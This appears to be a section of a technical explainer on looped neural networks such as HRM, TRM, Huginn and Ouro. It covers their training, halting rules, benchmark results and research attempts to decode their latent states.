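Computing exact gradients through so many layers would mean storing every intermediate state. HRM instead borrows from deep equilibrium models, whose gradient formula contains the inverse of I − J, where J describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. That inverse equals

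I + J + J² + J³ + …

and HRM keeps only the first term. In practice, training computes gradients through the last call of each module and treats everything before that as constant. Take the one-number rule h → 0.5h + w. Its fixed point is 2w, so raising w by 0.1 raises the fixed point by 0.2. The one-step approximation predicts a rise of 0.1, which is in the right direction but half the size.

The approximation assumes that the state has reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objects in *Less is More* that HRM makes only four calls before the two that carry gradients. The states were still changing even in a longer run that Wang and colleagues plotted.

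HRM also uses a training method called deep supervision. After each round, training scores the answer, updates the weights and starts the next round from the current state, without passing gradients back between rounds. The network therefore learns to improve whatever state it receives, much as the maze networks did when trained with the progressive loss.

To determine when to halt, HRM estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. Stopping earns a reward of 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Like Graves's halting unit, this lets the model run for less time on easy inputs. It is mainly used in training, where HRM averaged fewer than two rounds per Sudoku, whereas in the benchmark tests it ran all 16 rounds.

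### One network that revises its answer

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the two states have a simpler interpretation. The high-level state is the current answer, and the low-level state is working memory. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) calls them y and z and updates both with a single two-layer network:

```
repeat for up to 16 rounds:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x, y, z)    # update the working memory
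        y = net(y, z)           # revise the answer
    in training only:
        score decode(y) and adjust the weights
        stop if the halting head judges y correct
```

The network can tell which of its two jobs to do because only the update of z includes the puzzle x.

The last column of a Sudoku printed in the TRM paper shows what one round could accomplish. The column already contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. Together with the clues in the corresponding rows and boxes, this leaves the following options for its empty cells:

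| Row | Options | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6, 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 5, 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 6, 8, 9 | 8 |

Suppose y currently has a 5 in row 4. A round might then go as follows:

1. In the first update of z, the vector for row 4 collects the clues and narrows the options to 5 and 9. The vector for row 2 narrows to 5.
2. In the second update, row 4 receives the result from row 2, which leaves only 9.
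3. In the third and fourth updates, row 3 loses the 9 and becomes 6, and row 8 becomes 8.
4. After two more updates of z, the update of y replaces the 5 in row 4 with a 9.
5. Two more cycles do the same for cells that depend on this column. The halting head then estimates whether the entire grid is correct.

The architecture could be used this way, but researchers have not observed it. When Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded both states of a trained model, y gave the solution and z gave meaningless digits. Elimination alone is also not enough to solve most of the test puzzles. Wang and colleagues report that a good conventional solver backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle.

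TRM computes gradients through all seven calls of the last cycle instead of using HRM's one-step approximation. This made the largest difference of any change Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau tested. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudokus with the full gradients and 56.5% with the approximation. Using four layers instead of two, with fewer loops to keep the depth similar, lowered the score to 79.5%. She suspects that larger networks overfit when they have so few puzzles to learn from.

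### Scores and training data

The models learn from finished answers, with no pretraining on text and no examples of the intermediate steps. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. The table gives the scores from Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper. "Direct prediction" is a transformer of HRM's size that does not loop.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
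|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. The researchers also made 1,000 shuffled versions of each training puzzle. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, each with 30×30 squares and a shortest route longer than 110 steps. HRM's paper also reports nearly perfect Sudoku results, but these came from a model trained on 3.8 million puzzles. A transformer without loops reached 16.9% on that larger set.

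ARC-AGI puzzles show two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. TRM's paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, mostly because the model did so much with so few parameters. TRM's ARC scores are far from the best today. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has since verified ARC-AGI-1 scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). On ARC-AGI-2, Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison included a system built on Grok-4 that scored 29.4%, and the winner of ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set of puzzles. Those figures are from 2025, and the current best is probably well above them.

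### Where HRM's ARC score comes from

ARC Prize tested HRM on puzzles that were not public, then removed or replaced its parts one at a time. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports scores of 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score was lower than HRM's score on the public puzzles, but the drop was too small to suggest that HRM had merely overfitted to them.

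HRM's hierarchy contributed little to its score. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, while keeping the outer rounds, lowered the score by at most about five percentage points. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of that difference.

The outer rounds mattered far more. Allowing one round of refinement in training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training with the rounds rather than from running them on the test puzzles. A model trained with up to 16 rounds and tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one round.

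Augmentation (adding rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle) was also essential, though 300 copies worked almost as well as the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues used, and 30 came within 4% of the best result. At test time, HRM solves the copies separately and takes a vote. ARC Prize found that using fewer votes did little harm if the model had been trained on many copies. Voting still helps, since *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM scored 10.75 points higher with 1,000 votes than with a single pass.

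HRM trains on a puzzle's example pairs beforehand and doesn't receive them when it solves the test grid. Instead, it receives the puzzle's identification code, which determines which learned rule it applies. When the ARC Prize team trained HRM only on the example pairs from the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the other 560 puzzles in the training set, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full set. TRM uses the same kind of code, and its score fell to zero when the code was replaced with a blank or random one.

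So the network learns a puzzle's rule mostly during training, when gradient descent encodes it in the weights, and the loops then apply it. The ARC scores are therefore poor evidence that looped networks search for rules during inference. Sudoku and mazes are better tests of search during inference, because their rules are always the same and the network has to work out each answer from the grid.

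Later work on Sudoku agrees that two modules are unnecessary, but something about the two speeds does seem to help. Jolicoeur-Martineau's score fell from 87.4% to 71.9% when she merged TRM's two states. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, got the same kind of merged model to over 99% on its training puzzles but only 52–57% on new ones. They fixed this by turning each number in the state into a running average:

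s ← (1 − a) × s + a × f(s, x)

Some numbers have a close to 1 and keep little besides the latest result, while others have a small a and change slowly. The decoder reads only the slow ones. A single state with this design beat their own TRM by 3.8 points, which suggests that the separate answer state mainly prevented overfitting.

### Refinement or guessing

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate answers and thought they resembled a different method for each task. On mazes, HRM seemed to explore several paths and drop the blocked ones. On Sudoku, it seemed to backtrack from dead ends, as in depth-first search. They left it to later research to determine which methods HRM actually uses.

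Ren and Liu (2026) argue in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM guesses. Its error falls smoothly from round to round when averaged over many Sudokus, but on a single puzzle it usually drops a little, stays level for many rounds and then suddenly falls to zero, though on some puzzles it never does. While the error is level, the latent state stays near a false fixed point, a state that hardly changes although it decodes to a wrong answer.

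On one puzzle, HRM had a false fixed point as well as the correct one, and each attracted nearby states. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two rounds when it started on the correct side of the boundary between the two groups of states, but otherwise stayed stuck for many rounds or permanently. HRM is therefore not path independent on such puzzles, unlike the best maze networks.

HRM also sometimes failed on puzzles that were almost finished. Ren and Liu blanked a single row or cell in completed Sudokus. HRM kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes never found the one missing digit. All of its training puzzles had been hard, so it had seldom been trained to keep a correct answer unchanged. Adding partly solved copies to the training set eliminated these failures and raised the score on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

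If HRM guesses, more attempts should help. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits of each puzzle to create nine equivalent ones, ran HRM on each and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. This alone raised accuracy to 73.2%. Also training on the easier puzzles and using versions of the model saved at ten points in training raised it to 96.9%.

These results show that a single run often gets trapped, but they don't rule out search. A backtracking program can also make no visible progress for a long time and then finish quickly, because one correct digit in a Sudoku can settle many others. With a time limit, such a program would also benefit from more attempts. HRM's tendency to stay near a wrong answer, instead of rejecting it and trying something else, is stronger evidence against systematic search.

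Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, favour the view that HRM refines its answer gradually. On Sudoku, freezing the high-level state early lowered HRM's per-cell accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing it after about eight rounds lowered it very little. Copying a later state into an earlier round slightly improved the answer. When they copied in states from other puzzles, the output shifted towards those puzzles' clues, sometimes overwriting clues in the grid HRM was supposed to solve. The high-level state therefore holds a candidate solution that later rounds use.

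But their curves are averages over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu found that averages look smooth even when single runs jump. The two accounts are compatible if HRM improves part of the grid early, gets stuck and sometimes escapes. On mazes, HRM refines the route little, since most of it is in place after the first update. The intermediate route is also stored mainly in the low-level state, so "planner" is not a reliable description of the high-level module.

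### Answers that settle before the loops end

As on mazes, models settle early on ARC puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* found that TRM reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step, and Wang and colleagues saw little gain from extra rounds. Extra rounds help more on hard Sudokus. HRM models trained with at most eight rounds solved more of them when run for 16, and Glass and colleagues cite work in which TRM kept solving more as the number of loops rose far beyond that used in training.

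The latent state may keep changing after the answer has stopped changing. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, measured how long HRM's state took to approach a fixed point that decodes to the correct solution. The median was 1,032 layers, or 43 rounds. HRM solves more than half of the puzzles in its usual 16 rounds, so the correct answer typically appears long before the state settles.

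They trace the delay to slow oscillations. Suppose one part of the state halves its distance from the fixed point at every step, while another part oscillates around the fixed point and loses only a tenth of its distance per step. The first part's distance falls below 1% of its starting value after seven steps, and the second's after 44. If the oscillating part also disturbs the rest of the state, the whole state settles at the slower rate.

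To test this, Park and Rusch removed the oscillating part of the state once, near the solution, and let the network continue as normal. The state settled sooner and the decoded answer was unchanged. In another model, suppressing oscillation before the answer had settled reduced accuracy. Oscillation can therefore help at first and be unnecessary later, so it is hard to tell from movement alone whether a network is still working on a problem.

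### Solutions as fixed points

Several designs from 2026 train the network so that solutions are fixed points, or attractors, which are fixed points that pull in nearby states. Park and Rusch describe how three of them differ:

- The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) loops until its state stops changing and damps oscillations that would prevent this.
- Equilibrium Reasoners learn attractors that depend on the puzzle and are meant to correspond to valid solutions. They can start from several states, which gives them more chances of landing near a correct one.
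- Attractor Models define the answer as the fixed point itself and compute gradients from the fixed-point equation, as deep equilibrium models do.

Park and Rusch's own design, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), can halt while part of its state is still changing. It treats the numbers in each cell's vector as pairs, like coordinates on a plane, and its decoder ignores any rotation that turns all of a cell's pairs by the same angle. QRR halts when the state is changing only by such rotations.

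The table gives their comparison. The mazes in Maze-Unique have only one route, so no correct alternative counts as an error.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| TRM with attention | 75.7% | 58.0% |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| FPRM | 91.5% | 94.7% |
| QRR | 97.9% | 97.0% |

The figures come partly from released models and partly from reruns, and FPRM reached only 83.7% on Sudoku when Park and Rusch trained it themselves. Still, training for stable solutions seems to help. TRM without attention also does well, solving 87.4% of the Sudokus, and it doesn't need a fixed point. When Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's loops with a fixed-point solver, the results got worse.

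A model's state can also stop changing when its answer is wrong. On Sudoku-Extreme, 8.9% of the answers on which FPRM halted were incorrect, compared with 0.1% for QRR, although QRR failed to halt on 2% of puzzles. QRR also halted sooner, after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM.

### Do these models evaluate candidates?

One part of HRM and TRM, the halting head, does evaluate candidates. It learns to predict whether the current answer is correct without being given the solution. In a single test run, though, its prediction doesn't affect the answer, because the model always runs all 16 rounds.

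Glass and colleagues report that the Probabilistic TRM, which adds noise to create many parallel runs and uses the halting head to choose among them, raises accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme to 98.75%. The system as a whole performs a search, since it generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. But people designed the selection step, which runs outside the loop.

The number of rule violations would be the most natural thing for a Sudoku network to measure inside the loop. Ren and Liu define a score that counts repeated digits in every row, column and box. A finished grid with one wrong digit scores 3, because that digit repeats once each in its row, column and box. The score had a shallow minimum near the false fixed point they mapped, so moving towards the true solution raised it slightly before lowering it to zero. A process that only ever reduced conflicts would get stuck there too.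 Ren and Liu offer this as a hypothesis and say it is premature to claim that HRM optimizes the score.

Rodrigues and Kang's probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule, so the state contains information about conflicts. But when the researchers removed the directions the probes used, HRM did no worse than when they removed random ones. This doesn't prove that HRM ignores conflicts, because it might store the same information elsewhere. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which split a state into many separate features. Removing the 50 most active features had about the same effect as removing 50 random ones.

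The evidence for internal search is weaker for HRM than for the Sokoban agent, in which researchers found the weights that make one route suppress another. HRM carries a candidate solution from round to round and revises it, and more rounds help on Sudoku. Both effects could occur because the repeated updates converge to an attractor, without the network comparing candidates. Similarly, repeatedly replacing x with (x + 1) / 2 brings it closer to 1 without comparing the values along the way.

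## Huginn, a language model that can loop dozens of times

HRM and TRM each learn a single kind of puzzle. To find out whether looping also helps a general language model, Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a prototype with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens, mostly web text, scientific writing and code. Huginn comes from a single full training run. Several groups have since examined its latent states.

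### Prelude, core and coda

Huginn has eight layers in three groups. The first two layers, called the prelude, turn the text into vectors. The middle four, called the core, run in a loop. The last two, called the coda, turn the final state into scores for the next token.

Huginn loops only its middle layers because earlier studies of ordinary language models found that the first and last layers have distinct functions, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable.

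On each loop, the model performs input injection: a table of weights called the adapter combines each token's vector from the prelude with its current state. Both vectors and the result are 5,280 numbers long. Geiping and colleagues compare the core to gradient descent, which needs the data at every step.

The core starts from a random state so that it learns to reach the same result wherever it starts. Anil and colleagues had linked this property, called path independence, to better use of extra loops. The designers also tried giving the core the loop number as an input, as the Universal Transformer does, but those models did not work with more loops than they had been trained on.

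### Training for any number of loops

The number of loops is random during training, with a mean of about 32. Under the paper's formula, about half of the draws are below 29, about 6% are above 64, and fewer than one in 500 are above 128. The coda therefore has to predict well from states of many depths, and users can choose the loop count after training.

When training draws 100 loops, the computation passes through 400 core layers, and exact gradients would require storing the states from all of them. Geiping and colleagues compute gradients through only the last eight loops, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of earlier loops. The prelude is still updated at every training step, because its output enters each of those eight loops. The method resembles the progressive loss for maze networks.

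Two earlier attempts at the full-size model failed, although similar designs had worked at small scale. In the first, each loop made the states of different tokens more alike until they were nearly identical, and the model stopped improving. The second attempt recovered from this, but its core learned to ignore the incoming state. Its predictions were equally good after one loop and after 32, which shows that a model can loop without learning to use the loops. The third run succeeded with extra normalization in every layer, a learned adapter and a learning rate ten times lower than in the first run.

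### Accuracy by loop count

The table, from the conference version of Geiping and colleagues' paper, shows the percentage of questions Huginn answered correctly without seeing any examples first. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and SciQ contain science questions. These ARC tests are unrelated to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense about everyday situations.

| Loops | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | SciQ | HellaSwag | PIQA |
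|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 55.3 |
| 4 | 49.1 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 65.1 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 69.5 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 75.8 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 38.8 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 76.2 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Most of the gain came in the first eight loops, and going from 16 to 32 added little. Looping also helped on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Given eight worked examples and room to write out its steps, Huginn solved none of the problems with one loop and about 42% with 32 loops.

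Accuracy also levels off after more loops when the prompt contains more useful information. On ARC-Challenge, it stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops with no examples in the prompt, about 20 with one example, and 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

Geiping and colleagues also tested Huginn on plain addition, with 50 trials for each type of problem. With 32 loops, it reliably added two numbers of up to four or five digits, but it rarely added four or five single-digit numbers correctly. When the numbers had two or three digits, it needed more than 16 loops to solve problems with any consistency, and more loops did not always help.

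Running Huginn for more loops than it averaged in training brings little benefit or harm, so it doesn't show the severe overthinking of the standard chess networks. On MT-Bench, which scores chat answers out of ten, it got 5.69 with 64 loops and 5.66 with 32, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested Huginn on GSM8K with up to 256 loops, telling it to give only the final answer. It solved 3.1% of problems with four loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256.

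### Comparison with ordinary models

At 32 loops, Huginn performs far more arithmetic than an ordinary transformer of its size. Training it took about as much compute as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter transformer on the same number of tokens. The GSM8K column in the table gives the score with written steps allowed but without a chat format. Adding a chat format raised Huginn's score to about 42%.

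| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 34.6 | 66.7 | 4.6 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 40.3 | 75.5 | 7.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 57.4 | 80.5 | 66.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B, early version | 32 billion | 0.8 trillion | 54.7 | 79.9 | 32.4 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 38.2 | 65.2 | 34.6 |

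Huginn does well for its number of parameters. The early version of OLMo-2-32B is a stricter comparison, because it was trained on the same number of tokens with roughly the same compute. It beat Huginn by wide margins on science and common sense, while Huginn was slightly ahead on GSM8K and clearly ahead on harder mathematics and code. Huginn's training data was heavily weighted towards mathematics and code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

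Geiping and colleagues also trained a second model with the same number of parameters and the same data, but ran its core only once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 2.2% of GSM8K problems, while Huginn solved 10.2%. Huginn also did better on SciQ, which mostly requires recalling facts, but the relative gain was much smaller. This shows that looping can improve a model without adding parameters. Because the second model used far less compute, the experiment doesn't show whether looping is a better use of compute than distinct layers, a comparison the researchers leave to future work.

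Looping seems to help more with using information than with storing it. On OpenBookQA, adding a relevant fact to the prompt raised Huginn's score by 11 points and OLMo-2-7B's by 7. On hard tasks, training from 180 to 800 billion tokens improved Huginn mainly when it used repeated loops. Its 32-loop score on GSM8K rose from 10% to 42%, while its one-loop score on hard tasks hardly changed.

### Stopping when another loop changes little

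Huginn has no learned halting rule, but users can stop it when its prediction has settled. Geiping and colleagues compare the next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the loop before, using the KL divergence. This is the sum over all tokens of

p × ln(p / q)

where p is a token's new probability and q its previous one. Huginn stops when the sum is below 0.0005. If there were only two possible tokens, a change from 70% and 30% to 72% and 28% would give 0.00097, so the model would continue. A change to 71% and 29% would give 0.00024, and it would stop.

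This early-stopping rule needs no extra training and hardly affected quality. The MT-Bench score was 5.56 with the rule and 5.63 without it. On MMLU exam questions, Huginn stopped soonest on high-school mathematics and averaged 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios. The number of loops measures how long the prediction of each next word takes to settle, which may have little to do with how hard the whole problem is, since a mathematical answer can be difficult to find and still contain many predictable words.

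The latent states of different tokens settle at different speeds too. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops and measured how far each token's earlier states were from its last one. In a request for help making a bomb, the states settled most slowly at the words "really wronged", which explained the writer's motive, and Huginn then refused the request. The states for three full stops in a row settled at three different rates. Training used the same number of loops for every token in a sequence, so it didn't explicitly teach the model to treat tokens differently.

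Tokens don't simply settle in reading order either. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), the correlation between a token's position and the number of loops it needed was only 0.14, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones.

### Settling, circling and drifting

To see how the states move, Geiping and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted each token's path along the first six directions and found three patterns:

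- Most simple tokens settled at a fixed point.
- Some states circled. One example was the token "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette. Words such as "makes" and "thinks" also often produced circles.
- A few states kept drifting in one direction. Geiping and colleagues call these "sliders", and suggest that the model could use them to count its loops.

The patterns were the same across up to five random starting states, so they depend on the text and not on the initial noise. The circles resemble the periodic patterns that some ordinary transformers use for arithmetic, but the paper doesn't test whether Huginn calculates with them or whether sliders count anything.

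Later work has confirmed that the states circle but has not explained why. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to each layer inside the core and to every test problem in GSM8K. Circling also occurred within the core, often alongside layers whose states settled. Park and Rusch note that such motion could be part of a computation or a disturbance that fades slowly, as some of the oscillation in HRM turned out to be.

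On ordinary text, Huginn's state mostly settles as the model loops. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) measures the change per loop on 1,000 text sequences and finds that Huginn's states and attention patterns both stabilize over 32 loops. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measures whether a small disturbance to the state grows or shrinks. A value below 1 means that it shrinks, and Huginn scored 0.892, while the four other models tested all scored above 1. Halving Huginn's loops raised its prediction error by only 0.0018 nats, a 0.2% rise in perplexity. The paper cautions that its results do not establish why Huginn is stable, though random loop counts in training are an obvious explanation.

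A state can circle and settle at once by moving in a shrinking spiral. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, observed this in a small 12-layer model with three separate loops, one after another. The change per loop shrank quickly within 5 to 10 loops. Each change also pointed in a different direction from the last, typically 50 to 60 degrees away late in training. Moving from one looped block to the next changed the state far more than a typical loop did, which is why they describe the dynamics as having two scales.

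Pappone and colleagues used this to design a halting rule. The rule measures the difference between one change and the next, which they call the acceleration, and stops the loop when this has been small twice in a row. Loosening the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy, while a rule based on the size of a single change lost accuracy when loosened as far. But at the angles they measured between successive changes, the difference between two changes of equal size is 84–100% as large as either change, so the two rules measure nearly the same thing. Requiring two small values in a row may explain much of the advantage.

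### Looking for a hidden chain of thought

If Huginn reasons step by step in its latent states, the intermediate results might appear there before the answer does. Lu and colleagues looked for them with two decoders. The logit lens applies the table of weights that normally produces the final token scores to a state from the middle of the computation. The coda lens first runs the state through the two coda layers. Both rank every token in the vocabulary by its score.

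The test had 2,000 short problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. The researchers told Huginn to answer immediately, gave it four examples of doing so, and ran it for 16 loops. It got only 19% right.

The two lenses gave different results for the same state. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens produced mostly digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer". A researcher who used only one lens at one layer could easily conclude that the state contained nothing about the sum.

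For the main test, Lu and colleagues chose 67 problems that Huginn had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn were following a chain of thought, 6 should top the ranking first and 7 later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked higher. For most problems, the two briefly changed places around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model revised the answer using the intermediate result. The researchers did not investigate this further.

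They also tested Huginn on GSM8K with and without written reasoning steps. Without them, it never solved more than 5% of the problems, however many times it looped. With them, it solved 25% under strict marking and 38% when answers in any format counted, so looping was no substitute for writing out the steps on these problems.

### What a failure to decode can show

Lu and colleagues conclude that their results give little evidence of a latent chain of thought that people can read, but don't rule one out. Both lenses detect only single tokens, so they would miss a result that the model stores in another form. The test also sampled only one of the four layers in each loop, so if Huginn computed 6 and then 7 within a single loop, the two would seem to appear together. Huginn also solves only a fifth of such problems, so it may rarely carry out a chain of steps at all.

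A newer decoder, described in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, reveals more. Wang and Reid built it by measuring how a small change to the state at one layer affects the state at a later layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers that converts the earlier state into the form used at the later layer, so that the output weights can be applied to it. The conversion worked only over one or two loops, so they made separate tables for different loops.

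Huginn was given the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" was the top-ranked token by the second or third loop, and it still ranked first with the lenses for later loops. A single lens aimed at the final loop would not have shown it until the fourteenth loop.

Wang and Reid then tested whether Huginn uses the information that the lens reads. Removing the answer's direction from the state made every previously correct answer wrong, while removing an unrelated word's direction changed none. When they replaced a concept that Huginn was about to name with another, the new concept appeared among Huginn's top five tokens in 124 of 126 cases.

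But these experiments mostly found the answer, not a series of steps leading to it. One question required Huginn to identify Italy as the boot-shaped country before naming its former currency. "Italy" hardly appeared in the states, and Huginn wrongly answered "the Euro". Swapping the intermediate concept in two-step questions changed the answer as intended in only 5 of 90 cases, although Huginn answered just 28% of those questions correctly without the swap.

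The researchers also found that Huginn doesn't keep its answer in memory from loop to loop. Partway through a run, they replaced the injected input with a prompt that differed by one word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the change at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one ranked near the top within about four. When they cut off the input after the seventh loop, the answer disappeared almost immediately. Huginn seems to recompute the answer from the text on every loop. The maze networks similarly recovered when researchers gave them the state from another maze. The test prompts were short and factual, so Huginn might need to build up results over many loops to solve harder problems.

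This lens can also miss information, because it detects only what affects the next token. It could miss a plan for later in the text, for example, since it can't distinguish a thought the model isn't using yet from one that is absent. Failure to decode a thought is therefore evidence against one form of storage at the layers tested, and that evidence is stronger when the same method has found similar information elsewhere in the model. The consequences for oversight depend on more than these lenses, since a monitor can also read the text a model writes.

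### The case for reasoning without words

Geiping and colleagues give several reasons for having models reason in latent states. Teaching a model to write long chains of thought requires worked examples in each subject, while a looped model can learn from ordinary text. Long chains also need long context windows, which take more memory, while loops add no text. Looping also does more computation per parameter, so the processors training the model spend less time exchanging data. Finally, the researchers hope that a model with few parameters and a lot of computation will learn general methods instead of memorizing facts.

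Huginn's results support some of these arguments. The model learned to benefit from loops without any data designed for looping, and it solved the grade-school word problems in GSM8K only with repeated computation. But its training data included many worked mathematical solutions, and its best GSM8K scores came from combining loops with written steps. The argument about context length is weaker if the model still has to write those steps to do well.

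The most ambitious argument from Huginn's developers is that some thinking, such as spatial reasoning, physical intuition and the planning of movements, may not be expressible in words. They also suggest that a model could explore several directions at once in its latent state, whereas a written chain of thought follows one. The Sokoban agent gives the second idea some support, since its state held rival routes that suppressed each other. Huginn's states contain answers that affect the output and improve over the first loops, but no experiment has shown several candidates competing in those states or a mechanism that evaluates them.

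## Language models that loop two to four times

Huginn can run its core dozens of times, but later looped models, including one with 750 billion parameters, use two to four loops. Each extra loop takes as much compute as the one before and improves the model less.

### Ouro

A team from ByteDance and several universities introduced the Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Ouro has no prelude or coda, so the whole stack of layers loops. Four loops give the two models effective depths of 96 and 192 layers. Ouro also has no input injection, so the text enters only at the start.

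The researchers had planned to use eight loops and trained a 24-layer model that way for the first three trillion tokens. Its error kept spiking and its gradients oscillated, so they reduced the number of loops to four. At the same point, they duplicated the 24 layers to make the larger model, then continued training both models.

An exit gate determines how many of the four loops each token uses. It outputs stopping probabilities that weight each loop's loss, as in PonderNet, and the last loop gets the remaining probability.

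By itself, this would teach the model to use all four loops every time. Later loops usually predict a little better, so the gate shifts probability towards them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which attracts still more probability. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues subtract an entropy term from the loss for each token:

loss = Σ pₜ × ℓₜ − β × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

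Here pₜ is the probability of stopping at loop t, and ℓₜ is that loop's prediction error. The entropy H is 0 when all the probability is on one loop and ln 4, or about 1.39, when it is spread evenly over four. With β at 0.05, moving from an even spread to the fourth loop alone adds 0.07 to the loss through the entropy term. The move therefore lowers the total loss only if the fourth loop's error is more than 0.07 below the average of the four. Unlike PonderNet's prior, which favoured stopping early, the entropy term favours no particular loop.

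After the main training, the researchers froze the language model and trained the gate separately to predict whether another loop would help. The target for continuing is

σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If another loop lowers the error by 0.05, the target is 0.90. If it doesn't lower the error at all, the target is still 0.44, so the gate never gets a firm instruction to stop. The user decides how much cumulative stopping probability is enough.

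On the MMLU exam questions, this gate reached about 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when the model always ran four. Without its separate training, the gate scored about 64%. A much simpler rule, which stops when the latent state changes little from one loop to the next, scored within one or two points of the trained gate.

### Ouro against larger models

The table compares Ouro, before any fine-tuning, with ordinary transformers from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. BBH tests reasoning, MATH500 tests competition mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

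| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Ouro does about as well as models with roughly three times as many parameters, but it doesn't save compute. Running its 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much compute per token as running an ordinary model with 5.6 billion, which is more than Qwen3-4B needs. Ouro did train on much less text than the Qwen3 models, which trained on 36 trillion tokens.

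It is unclear how much of this comes from looping, because the models were trained on different data. The later stages of Ouro's training used a lot of mathematics and code, and the last stage included questions with worked solutions. This data could account for much of Ouro's lead on MATH500.

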